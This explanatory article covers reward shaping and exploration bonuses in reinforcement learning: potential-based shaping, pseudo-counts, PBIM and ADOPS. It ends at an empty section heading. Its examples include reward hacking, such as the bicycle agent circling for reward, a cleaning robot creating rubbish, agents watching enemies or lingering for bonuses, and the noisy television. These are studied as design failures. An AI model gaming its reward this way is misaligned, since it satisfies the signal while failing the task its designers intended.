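# Rewards that a reinforcement learning agent designs for itself

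## What it means for an agent to design its own reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The world it acts in, real or simulated, is called its environment. At every step, the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts, it changes its choices to increase its total reward. Developers have used this method to train programs that play Go and Atari games, as well as many robot controllers, and they also use it in the later training of large language models.

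A person usually writes the rule that determines an agent's reward. The easiest rule to write gives a reward only when the task is done, such as when the agent wins the game or puts the object in the box, but learning from such a rule can take a very long time. One remedy is to let the agent compute additional rewards for itself during training, such as a small reward for reaching a place it has not seen before. The task reward is the reward the environment gives for the task itself. A self-generated reward is any training signal that the learning agent, or a process running alongside its training, computes for the agent. Researchers still judge the agent by the task reward alone, so a self-generated reward is useful only if it helps the agent do better on the task or learn it sooner.

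### A corridor with one reward

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. It starts in cell 0 and can step left or right, but a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The state is the number of the agent's current cell. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and the best policy in this corridor is to go right in every cell.

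The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives *t* steps after the first step is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to cell 5 collects its reward of 1 on the fifth step and has a return of 0.9⁴, or 0.656. An agent that wastes ten steps on the way gets only 0.229. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on, given its policy. Under the best policy, the values of cells 0 to 4 are 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. An agent that had this list, called the value function, would have nothing left to learn, because it could follow the rising values to the end.

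Getting the list is hard because the agent has no reward to learn from until it reaches the end of the corridor once. An untrained agent steps left or right at random and needs 30 steps on average to reach cell 5. In a corridor 100 steps long, the average is 10,100. If every step left also returned the agent to the start, it would have to step right 20 times in a row to reach the end of a 20-step corridor, which would take about two million steps on average.

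Once an agent has found a reward, it must still work out which earlier actions caused it, a problem called credit assignment. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it moves that estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. If all the estimates start at zero and the agent happens to walk straight to cell 5, only the estimate for stepping right from cell 4 changes, because every earlier step earned no reward and led to a state whose estimates were still zero. The second straight walk raises the estimate for cell 3 above zero, and the start cell's estimate stays at zero until the fifth. An untrained agent also wanders, so a typical episode takes 30 steps when only five were needed, and the single reward of 1 at the end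 doesn't show which five.

The doctoral thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) attributes both difficulties to a sparse reward, one that is zero at almost every step. The two difficulties need different remedies. A bonus for unvisited cells will draw the agent down the corridor sooner, but it doesn't divide the final reward of 1 among the steps that led to it, and dividing that reward helps only after the agent has found it.

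### Who designs the reward, and what they know

Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), sort methods by who designs the reward and what the designer knows about the task. In expert-driven design, a teacher with full knowledge of the task writes a reward for the learner. In their own method, which is expert-driven, the teacher has already computed the best policies and looks for a reward that will quickly lead a learner to one of them. In agent-driven design, the agent designs its own rewards during training to explore better and converge sooner. An expert who knows where the corridor ends can reward the agent for every step to the right. The agent can't design that reward itself, because it has yet to learn that moving right is good, but it can count its visits to each cell and base a reward on those counts.

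An agent designs its own reward only in a loose sense. A person still writes the rule, such as "give more reward for states you have seen less", and the agent's experience determines the reward values.

Devidze and colleagues list several ideas behind agent-driven methods. One is the exploration bonus, an extra reward for states that are new or that the agent predicts poorly. The agent can count its visits to each state in a corridor, but it needs an estimate such as a pseudo-count in a video game, where almost no screen appears twice. Another idea is to build rewards from domain knowledge that falls short of a solution, such as a list of useful subgoals or a measure of distance to the goal. Credit assignment can also supply rewards for intermediate steps, as in RUDDER, which divides a late reward among the steps that contributed to it.

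The thesis also includes rewards that the agent learns. Training tunes the parameters of the reward function, often a neural network, along with the policy. LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient) adjusts these parameters according to their effect on the task return. SORS (Self-supervised Online Reward Shaping) ranks the agent's past attempts by task reward, then fits a reward function that reproduces the ranking. Devidze points out that SORS discards how much better one attempt was than another, which can mislead the agent when the task reward is noisy or contains distractions. Devidze's own method, ExploRS, combines a learned reward with an exploration bonus.

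Devidze and colleagues call the line between the two kinds of design "blurry at times". Their example is an expert's technique applied with very little expertise. Someone who roughly guesses which states are promising and rewards the agent for reaching them is using a teacher's method with hardly more knowledge than the agent has.

### Adding, replacing and redistributing

How a self-generated reward relates to the task reward matters as much as who made it, because the mathematical guarantees depend on that relationship. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classifies the possible relationships using categories created for that review, which are not standard in the field.

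A method may add its signal to the task reward. In the corridor, the agent might receive 0.1 for each cell it enters for the first time, plus the 1 at the end. The task reward still influences what the agent learns, and the theory of safe shaping described below applies directly only to this arrangement.

A method may replace the task reward with a substitute, such as the output of a learned model or a generated program, and the substitute may change during training. Whether the best policy under the substitute is also best for the task depends on how the two rewards are related, so each such method needs its own justification.

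A method may also redistribute the task reward. For example, instead of getting 1 on the last step, the agent gets 0.2 on each of the five steps that led there. This changes only the timing of the reward, not the undiscounted total for the episode. Bahrpeyma puts relabelling in the same class, though relabelling does not generally preserve the total. The best-known version, hindsight relabelling, scores a failed attempt as if where the agent ended up had been its goal.

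A fourth class of methods addresses the same difficulties but leaves the reward alone, changing instead how the agent picks its actions, which tasks it practises on, or something else. A self-generated reward that is added to the task reward or used in its place is usually called an intrinsic reward.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Adding another reward to the task reward can be risky, even though the task reward stays in the sum. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent has to balance a simulated bicycle while driving it to a specific place 1,000 metres away. The agent was very unlikely to reach such a distant target by accident while still learning to balance, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away.

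The agent learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a passage in which Randløv and Alstrøm give the radius as 20 to 50 metres. The agent received reward for heading towards the goal and no penalty for heading away, so it could collect unlimited reward by circling indefinitely. An expert designed this reward, and the learning algorithm was not at fault, but a reward that an agent computes for itself can contain the same loophole, with no person checking the numbers before training starts.

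### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward and proved which form is safe. Give every state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential. It might express how close the state is to the goal. Then, whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, add to the task reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

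the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. The theorem is that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. The converse holds too, in a qualified sense: for someone who can assume nothing about how the environment moves from state to state or what it pays, no other form of added reward is safe in every case. (Other forms can still be harmless in a particular environment.)

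The proof rests on a sum that collapses. Follow the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so shaping changes the return from a given starting state by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. In Q-learning notation, each true action value Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The value of every action available in a state changes by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

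A loop of three states shows what happens to the extra reward the bicycle agent gained by riding in circles. Suppose the agent can ride from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. The states have potentials 0, 5 and 10, with C the highest because it is nearest the goal. The discount factor is again 0.9. The table gives the added reward on each leg under three rules. The first rewards progress and ignores retreat, as with the bicycle. The second adds the next state's potential minus the current state's. The third does the same but multiplies the next state's potential by the discount factor before subtracting.

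| Leg | Counts for | Progress only | Plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | Potential-based, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B to C | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C to A | 0.81 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Discounted sum for one lap | | 9.5 | 1.4 | 0 |

Under the progress rule, a lap is worth 9.5, and an agent that circles forever collects about 35. Penalizing the retreat lowers the value of a lap only to 1.4, because the penalty comes last and is discounted the most. Only the potential-based rule brings the value to zero: 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. This is why γ in the shaping formula has to be the same discount factor that the agent uses in learning.

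Single steps of the loop can still earn shaping reward, and Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a cycle generates none. Starting from B, the shaping reward totals −1.355 over one lap and −5 over endless laps. Shaping contributes the same −5, which is −Φ(B), to every other policy from B, so circling gains nothing relative to the alternatives.

Episodes that end need one more condition. If C also has an exit to the goal, the potential of the goal state must be zero. The route A, B, C, goal then earns 4.5 + 3.6 − 8.1 = 0 in shaping, the same as a lap of the loop, so the two differ only in task reward. With a potential of 15 at the goal, finishing would add 0.729 × 15, or about 10.9. An episode can also end in failure, and a dead end with a high potential would give the agent a bonus too. Bahrpeyma credits Marek Grześ with showing in 2017 that breaking this condition changes the solution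 the agent converges to, and adds that a learned potential will not satisfy the condition by itself, so the programmer has to impose it.

The most helpful potential is the optimal value function. In the corridor, Φ(2) = 0.81 and Φ(3) = 0.9, so a step right from cell 2 earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while a step left earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, about −0.154. In every cell, the optimal action earns 0 and the wrong one earns an immediate negative reward, so an agent that considered only its next reward would act optimally. But anyone who can write down this potential has already solved the task, so in practice people use approximations. With an approximation, the theorem still guarantees that the optimal policy is unchanged, but not that the agent will learn it any faster.

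Even details that should be irrelevant affect how fast the agent learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the size of the task rewards, and that adding a constant to every potential can improve it. In theory the constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it does raise or lower the shaping reward of every step. An agent whose estimates start at zero treats an untried action as worth zero, so whether the reward for a good step is slightly above or below zero can decide whether the agent repeats the step or tries something else.

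### Potentials that change during learning

Ng and colleagues proved their theorem for a potential fixed in advance, but the rewards an agent generates for itself usually change as it learns. An agent that uses its own value estimates as the potential revises them after every step, and a novelty bonus shrinks as places become familiar. Some researchers believed that the potential had to converge before the agent could, but in at least one implementation the agent reached an optimal policy without needing the potential to converge.

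Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, explained why. They give the potential a second argument, the time:

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where *t* is the moment the agent arrived in *s* and *t′* the moment it arrives in *s′*. Each state's potential enters the sum twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and both times with the value it had on arrival. The terms cancel as before, and the return changes by −Φ(s₀, t₀). To illustrate the result, Devlin and Kudenko ran agents with random potentials that never stabilised.

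It is easy to subtract the wrong potential when the agent leaves a state. Suppose the agent arrives at B when Φ(B) is 5 and receives 0.9 × 5. Before it leaves, an update lowers Φ(B) to 2. If the program then subtracts 2 instead of 5, the agent keeps 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 in unearned reward. A policy that keeps visiting states just before their potentials fall could collect such rewards repeatedly.

As with a fixed potential, the discount factors must also match, the potentials must stay bounded, and the final potential must be zero in tasks that end. The proof also requires an agent that chooses actions by comparing their values, as the usual selection rules do, rather than by the absolute size of those values. For simple Q-learning, a fixed potential has the same effect on behaviour as starting the value estimates at Φ(s) and using no shaping. With a changing potential, no choice of starting values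 reproduces the agent's behaviour, so this kind of shaping can keep influencing exploration throughout training.

These conditions are harder to meet in modern systems, many of which store old steps in a replay buffer and learn from them again later. If the program recomputes one of the two potentials with current values and leaves the other as recorded, the potentials no longer cancel. Recomputing both is sound for each moment taken separately, but, as Bahrpeyma observes, the agent then faces a succession of slightly different problems, and the theorem does not cover how well a neural network learns in that case. When the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or the contents of its memory, the guarantee applies to a much larger system that includes those quantities, so it is not a guarantee about the original task.

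A bigger gap is that the usual exploration bonus is not a difference of potentials. The agent receives it on reaching a state and loses nothing on leaving, as with the bicycle's reward. Bahrpeyma reviews several corrections by Grant Forbes and colleagues. One subtracts the bonuses before the episode ends, so the agent is encouraged early but gains no net reward from them. In the small grid worlds that Forbes's group tested, uncorrected bonuses led agents to worse policies. Most widely used methods have no such correction and rely on the bonus fading as the agent learns.

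### Three properties of a good reward

Devidze's thesis judges rewards by three properties, and a method can have any of them without the others.

Invariance, or policy invariance, means that a policy that is optimal under the designed reward is also optimal under the task reward. The circling bicycle violates invariance. The thesis takes another example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, in which a cleaning robot earns reward for collecting rubbish and therefore makes more rubbish to collect.

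Informativeness is how much the reward speeds up learning. The 2021 paper measures it by how much better the best action looks than the other actions to an agent that counts only the rewards of the next few steps. In cell 2 of the corridor, left and right look equally good to such an agent under the task reward. After shaping with the optimal value function, they differ by 0.154, which is the true gap in long-run value. Devidze and colleagues prove that this difference is the same no matter how few steps the agent looks ahead.

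Interpretability is how easily a person can read the reward and find its faults. It conflicts with informativeness, because a reward that guides the agent everywhere has to be nonzero in almost every state. Devidze and colleagues use the number of states with nonzero reward as a rough proxy, treating fewer as more interpretable.

Their experiments show that a reward can have one of these properties without the others. In a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, they picked five important cells by hand and gave a reward of +1 there for correct actions and −1 for others, on top of the reward at the goal. This reward was easy to interpret, but the agent learned an inferior policy from it. When they kept the same five cells but let an optimiser choose the amounts, under the constraint that the best policy must remain best for the task, the agent no longer learned an inferior policy. In a second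 task, the agent had to fetch a key from one end of a line and carry it to the other. It failed to learn from the task reward, but learned well both from potential-based shaping and from a much sparser designed reward, which gave a large reward for picking up the key.

Devidze rates the common families of reward on all three:

| Kind of reward | Invariant | Interpretable | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
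| Paid only on completion | yes | yes | no |
| Hand-made, for example for subgoals | no | yes | yes |
| Potential-based shaping | yes | no | yes |
| Found by optimisation under constraints | yes | yes | no |
| Learned by the agent (LIRPG, SORS) | no | not applicable | yes |
| Structured, for example by logical rules | no | yes | no |

The ratings are coarse, and the row for learned rewards needs a qualification, which the thesis gives. LIRPG and SORS can improve their reward only after the agent has received some task reward, so both struggle when task reward is extremely sparse. In a long enough corridor, an agent using either method would start by wandering at random.

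## Bonuses for rarely visited states in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player guides a figure through rooms full of traps. Each of its three levels has 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a moving creature, pick up a key and walk back to open one of two doors. The player earns points at only a few moments, such as when picking up the key, and a single wrong move can kill the figure.

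In the mid-2010s, most Atari agents explored using ε-greedy, a rule under which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but takes a random one on a small share of steps. This is enough in many games, because random button presses soon score something. Montezuma's Revenge requires a long run of correct moves before the first reward, so random actions rarely reach one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports that two standard agents, DQN and A3C, averaged 0.02 and 0.06 points after training for 200 million frames each. When the researchers added a bonus for unfamiliar screens, the agents began to score.

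### Why optimism gives a guarantee

The bonus comes from a method for small problems, where the agent can keep a table of how often it has tried each action in each state. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) explains the idea with a slot machine that has several arms, each with an unknown average payoff. For each arm, the player calculates a range that probably contains the true average, then pulls the arm whose range has the highest upper limit.

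Suppose the range extends 1/√n above the average payoff seen in n pulls. Arm A has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls, so its range reaches 0.7. Arm B has averaged only 0.4 over 4 pulls, but its range reaches 0.9, so the player pulls B. If B keeps averaging 0.4, its upper end drops below 0.7 at its 12th pull and the player goes back to A. An arm's range can reach high because the arm pays well, in which case pulling it is right, or because the player knows little about it, in which case the pull supplies missing information. The formula uses 1/√n because the uncertainty in an average shrinks at that rate, so halving it takes four times as many pulls.

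Strehl and Littman's algorithm MBIE-EB (Model-Based Interval Estimation with Exploration Bonus) applies this to problems with many states. The agent records N(s, a), the number of times it has taken action *a* in state *s*, along with the average reward R̂(s, a) and the states that followed. From these records it computes values that satisfy

V(s) = max over *a* of [R̂(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) + β/√N(s, a)],

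where β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is inside the equation, so it also raises the values of the states that lead up to it. If the agent has rarely tried some action in cell 4 of the corridor, the values of cells 3, 2, 1 and 0 all rise a little, and the agent will walk four cells to try it.

Strehl and Littman prove that, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a bound on the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and is polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). It grows as S²A, ignoring logarithms. Doubling the length of the corridor with resets therefore multiplies the bound by about four, whereas each extra cell doubles the time that random wandering takes.

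The argument depends on the computed values being too high. An agent that follows these values may earn about as much as they predict, in which case it does at least as well as the best policy. It can earn much less only if it took actions with low counts, because its estimates for well-tried actions are accurate. Each shortfall therefore raises a low count, and the agent has only S × A counts to raise. The theorem limits the number of bad steps but not when they occur, since the agent may take a long time to reach a distant part of the environment, where it will make new mistakes.

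According to Bellemare and colleagues, Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proved in 2009 that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N cannot give a guarantee of this kind, because the agent stops exploring too soon. The size of the bonus also matters. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed a competing algorithm called V-MAX, complain that this family of methods needs careful tuning.

### Counting screens that never repeat

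A table of counts is useless for a video game. Bellemare's group shrank Atari's 210 × 160 pixel frames to 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still allows about 10^1593 possible images. If the creature in the first room stands one pixel further left, the image is new. Nearly every screen has a count of zero and would earn the same bonus, so the agent would learn nothing from the bonus about where to go.

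Bellemare and colleagues replaced the table with a density model, a program that learns to estimate how probable a screen is from the screens seen so far. Their model predicts each pixel from up to four neighbours above and to the left, then multiplies the pixel probabilities to get the probability of the whole screen. It can assign a sensible probability to a screen it has never seen if the screen is made of familiar parts.

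To get a count out of a probability, they looked at how much the probability changes after one more observation. Let ρ be the probability the model gives a screen before training on it, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same screen immediately afterwards. With a table of real counts, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of observations. Bellemare's group wrote down the same two equations for the density model, with an unknown pseudo-count N̂ and an unknown total n̂:

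ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Substituting that into the second and solving for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If an agent has seen a screen once in 100 observations, the screen's probability is 1/100 before the next sighting and 2/101 after it. The numerator of the pseudo-count is 1/100 × 99/101, or 99/10,100. The denominator is 2/101 − 1/100, which is also 99/10,100. The pseudo-count is therefore exactly 1, matching the one actual sighting. If the probability had risen only from 0.01 to 0.011, the pseudo-count would be 9.89. A small rise means that one more example changed the model little, so the screen counts as familiar.

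The probability the model gives a screen must not fall after the model trains on it, or the pseudo-count will be negative. The model must also learn more slowly as it sees more data, at roughly the rate 1/n, or its pseudo-counts will not stay in proportion to real counts. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) repeats both conditions and asks whether a better density model would improve exploration.

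Bellemare's group tested the pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They alternated 250,000 frames of waiting with 250,000 frames of walking up, and tracked the pseudo-count for reaching the far side. It was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the real count, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were well below the real counts (1,285 crossings and about 140,000 visits to the starting position), and the ratio between the pseudo-counts for the two positions was also inaccurate. These errors are tolerable for a bonus, since β rescales the numbers anyway and the bonus mainly needs to be larger for rarer screens.

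The word "unifying" in the paper's title refers to the link between pseudo-counts and another approach to exploration, which rewards the agent for whatever improves its predictions. One measure of improvement is the prediction gain, log ρ′ − log ρ, and the pseudo-count is approximately 1/(e^gain − 1). In the check case, the gain is 0.683 and the approximation gives 1.02. So being rarely seen and greatly improving the model's predictions are nearly equivalent properties of a screen, at least for models that learn by counting.

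### Fifteen rooms instead of two

In the main experiment, the agent received a bonus of β/√(N̂ + 0.01) on top of the game's points, where N̂ is the screen's pseudo-count and β = 0.05. A new screen earned a bonus of 0.5, a screen with a pseudo-count of 1 earned about 0.05, and a screen with a pseudo-count of 100 earned about 0.005. The learner was Double DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. Bellemare's group ran it five times on each of five hard games, with and without the bonus. They used the game's memory to record which rooms the agent entered, but the agent saw only the screen.

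After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the agent without it had seen two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, and one run consistently reached 6,600. These were records in 2016, and later methods have far surpassed them.

The agent's scores depended on both the bonus and a change that Bellemare's group made to how Double DQN learns. They mixed the full return of each episode into the target for its value estimates, so that a reward affected the estimates for earlier states sooner. Without that change, the agent with the bonus still explored far more than the agent without it, but its scores soon fell because the network couldn't maintain good value estimates.

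With A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy directly, the same kind of bonus raised the average score only to 142 points when losing a life ended the episode, and to 1,127 when it did not. Across 60 Atari games, the bonus reduced the number on which A3C failed to do much better than random play from 15 to 10. But it also cut the score from 32,613 to 15,078 in H.E.R.O. and from 34,363 to 8,706 in Up and Down. Bellemare and colleagues also compared bonus formulas on the 60 games. After 200 million frames, the bonus that shrinks as 1/√N̂ did best, ahead of 1/N̂ and the prediction gain.

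Strehl and Littman's guarantee does not apply here. MBIE-EB recomputes all its values at every step, so a bonus in any state immediately affects decisions in all the others. A neural network learns about the bonus slowly, from the agent's own experience, and the agent has to reach a new screen by chance before it can receive a bonus for it.

### Counting hash codes

In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) used a simpler method than a density model. They turned each screen into a short code and counted how often each code came up. Their basic method, SimHash, multiplies the pixel values by a matrix of random numbers and keeps only the signs of the results, for example 256 pluses and minuses. Similar screens tend to get the same code, and the bonus is β/√n, where n is the code's count.

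On Montezuma's Revenge, the results depended almost entirely on what went into the code. Tang's group scored 0 with raw pixels, 75 with a code from a neural network trained to compress the screen, and 238 with one from the average colours of large squares of the screen. Bellemare's agent scored 3,439 using screen images, and part of the gap may come from the learning algorithm, since the one Tang's group used doesn't reuse old experience. When Tang's group wrote a code by hand from the game's memory, using the room number, the character's approximate position and a few other entries, their best agent scored 6,600. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which counts features of the screen instead of whole screens, reports 2,745.

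The length of the code also mattered. In the game Frostbite, codes of 256 signs gave 4,683 points and codes of 512 gave 1,117, because the longer codes picked up trivial details and made every screen look new. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents averaged 5,661 points with the hand-written code. When Tang's group added the positions of the enemies in the first two rooms to the code, the average dropped to 1,672, because the agent could collect bonuses by standing at a distance and watching the enemies move. Adding random numbers instead of the enemies' positions lowered the average less, to 3,112.

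### When the bonus changes the best policy

A count bonus isn't potential-based, so a policy that is best for points plus bonus may do poorly on points alone. For example, the agent may watch the enemies to earn bonuses instead of scoring points.

The usual defence of these bonuses is that they fade as the agent revisits states. This holds in a small environment if the agent keeps its counts throughout training, but the fading is slow. A bonus of β/√n, where β is a constant and n is the number of visits to a state, takes 10,000 visits to fall to a hundredth of its initial value. In a large environment, the agent may keep earning bonuses for new combinations of enemy positions for as long as training lasts.

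Some bonuses don't fade over training because their visit counts reset to zero in each episode. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) works out when such a bonus makes it worthwhile for an agent to delay reaching the goal. The agent receives α/n for being in a state for the nth time in the episode, and 1 for reaching the goal. Suppose α = 0.02, γ = 0.995, and the agent has just entered a tile one step from the goal for the first time. Waiting one step reduces the discounted goal reward by 1 − 0.995 = 0.005, but adds a second-visit bonus of 0.02/2 = 0.01. The agent should therefore wait, wait once more for the third-visit bonus of 0.0067, and then go to the goal, since the fourth-visit bonus would only equal the loss from waiting. This remains the best policy under the combined reward however long training lasts.

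### Taking the bonus back

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the correction by Forbes and colleagues, subtracts all the bonuses on the last step of the episode. Because a later penalty is discounted more, the program first divides each bonus by γ once for every step since the agent received it. Suppose γ = 0.9, the agent earns bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on its first two steps, and the episode ends on the third. The program then subtracts 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9, or about 1.79. Discounted to the first step, the bonuses are worth 1 + 0.45 and the penalty is 0.81 × 1.79. Both equal 1.45, so they cancel.

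The same holds from any later moment. Any bonuses the agent collects from then on will be subtracted in full, so the only lasting effect is the subtraction of earlier bonuses, which the agent can no longer change. That amount is the same for every action, so the actions rank as they would under the task reward alone. The proof requires that episodes end and that each bonus be independent of the agent's later actions. Count bonuses meet the second condition, but a bonus for empowerment, which measures how much influence the agent will have over future states, does not.

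A bonus that totals zero still helps because the agent is slow to connect the penalty at the end with the bonuses that caused it. Until it does, it explores, and ideally it finds the task reward before it learns that exploring earns no net bonus. The method depends on the agent being poor at credit assignment, at least for a while.

Because bonuses are usually positive, the penalty is large, and as a side effect the agent may learn that the places where episodes end, including the goal, are bad. A normalised version therefore first subtracts the recent average bonus from each bonus, so that neither the bonuses nor the penalty is biased towards positive or negative values.

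Forbes's group tested both versions on DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The table gives the average episode length at the end of training and, in brackets, the number of training steps the agent took to settle on its policy.

| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
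| Task reward only | 35.9 (2.95 million) | 634.8 (never) | 634.8 (never) |
| Plain count bonus | 37.3 (1.46 million) | 60.5 (2.88 million) | 62.0 (6.07 million) |
| PBIM, not normalised | 37.1 (2.29 million) | 635.9 (never) | 634.7 (never) |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 (1.67 million) | 51.8 (1.67 million) | 51.2 (1.26 million) |

In the two harder settings, the agent could not solve the task without a bonus. Its final route was about ten steps longer with the plain bonus than with normalised PBIM, and PBIM without normalisation did no better than having no bonus. In the easiest setting, the plain bonus was fastest. Forbes's group attributed this to the PBIM agent learning too early that the bonus was worthless.

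In a second test, Forbes's group used a grid with a cliff along one side and a bonus based on prediction error, and deliberately made the bonus too strong. With the plain bonus, the agent never reached the goal, but with normalised PBIM it did as well as an agent with no bonus. On a longer cliff where exploration was necessary, agents trained with PBIM earned more than those trained on the task reward alone, but no agent learned a stable route.

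### From grid worlds back to Montezuma's Revenge

Episodes lasted at most 640 steps in the grid worlds but can last 4,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, where Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that PBIM fails completely. With γ = 0.99, the program has to divide a bonus from the first step by 0.99 about 4,500 times, making it more than 10^19 times as large. After penalties of that size, the agent settled on standing still and never scored a point.

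An obvious fix is to take each bonus back sooner. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) had already generalised PBIM to allow this, as Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), and proved that the general form covers every potential-based shaping reward. In the 2025 tests, the best delay was a single step, which avoids the explosion but leaves each bonus almost no time to influence the agent's behaviour. GRM scored significantly lower than the plain bonus.

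Forbes's group also tried shrinking the bonus to zero on a fixed schedule, a method called PIES. The agent did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. This weakens the defence that bonuses fade, because the agent still needed the bonus to keep reaching the points, even though removing it had made the reward correct again.

ADOPS (Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping) is based on the observation that PBIM and GRM are stricter than necessary. They make the bonus come out equal for every action, when it's enough that the best action stays best. For instance, a bonus equal to the task reward doubles every reward and doesn't change which action is best, yet GRM would cancel it.

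ADOPS needs separate running estimates of future task reward and future bonus. Call them V_E and V_I for the current state under the current policy, and let Q_E be the task value of one particular action. The action's combined value is Q_E plus its immediate bonus plus the discounted bonuses that follow. ADOPS compares this with V_E + V_I:

- If the action is worse for the task than the policy's average (Q_E < V_E), ADOPS lowers the bonus until the combined value is just below V_E + V_I. If it is already below, the bonus stays as it is.
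- If the action is at least as good as the average, ADOPS raises the bonus until the combined value reaches V_E + V_I, or leaves it alone if it is already there.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to walk to the goal or wait. Walking has a task value of 1.1 and no bonus. Waiting has a task value of 0.9 and bonuses worth 0.6, for a total of 1.5, which is higher than walking's 1.1. The average task value is V_E = 1, and the average bonus value is V_I = 0.3. ADOPS raises walking's total by 0.2, to 1.3, and lowers waiting's by slightly more than 0.2, to just under 1.3, so walking now has the higher total.

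The method doesn't require episodes and can handle bonuses that depend on future actions. But the proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. The first assumption is harder to meet, because an agent that has hardly scored has poor estimates of task value, and that is when it most needs a bonus. Forbes and colleagues therefore added a variant, ADOPES, which leaves the bonus uncorrected at the start and phases in the correction as the estimates improve.

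All versions of ADOPS finished with higher scores than PBIM, GRM and PIES, and ADOPES also beat the plain bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs of each). The evidence is modest because it comes from one game and one kind of bonus, and the p-value is for the best of three variants. Still, ADOPS was the only correction tested that kept the guarantee, under its assumptions, without lowering the agent's score.

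## Bonuses for prediction error and the noisy television

A prediction-error bonus rewards an agent for events it could not predict, whereas a count bonus rewards it for reaching states it has seldom seen. The agent trains a model alongside its policy to predict what each action will lead to, and the bonus grows with the model's error. The model predicts well in familiar places, so the agent receives little bonus there. It receives more in new places, and visiting them produces the data that improves the model and shrinks the bonus.

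The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this kind of reward in 1991. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), a flaw soon appeared: some events remain unpredictable however often the agent sees them. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) repeats Schmidhuber's example of a television showing white noise. No model can predict the next pixels, so the error never falls, and the agent can keep earning bonuses by staying in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy television problem.

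### A coin in the corridor

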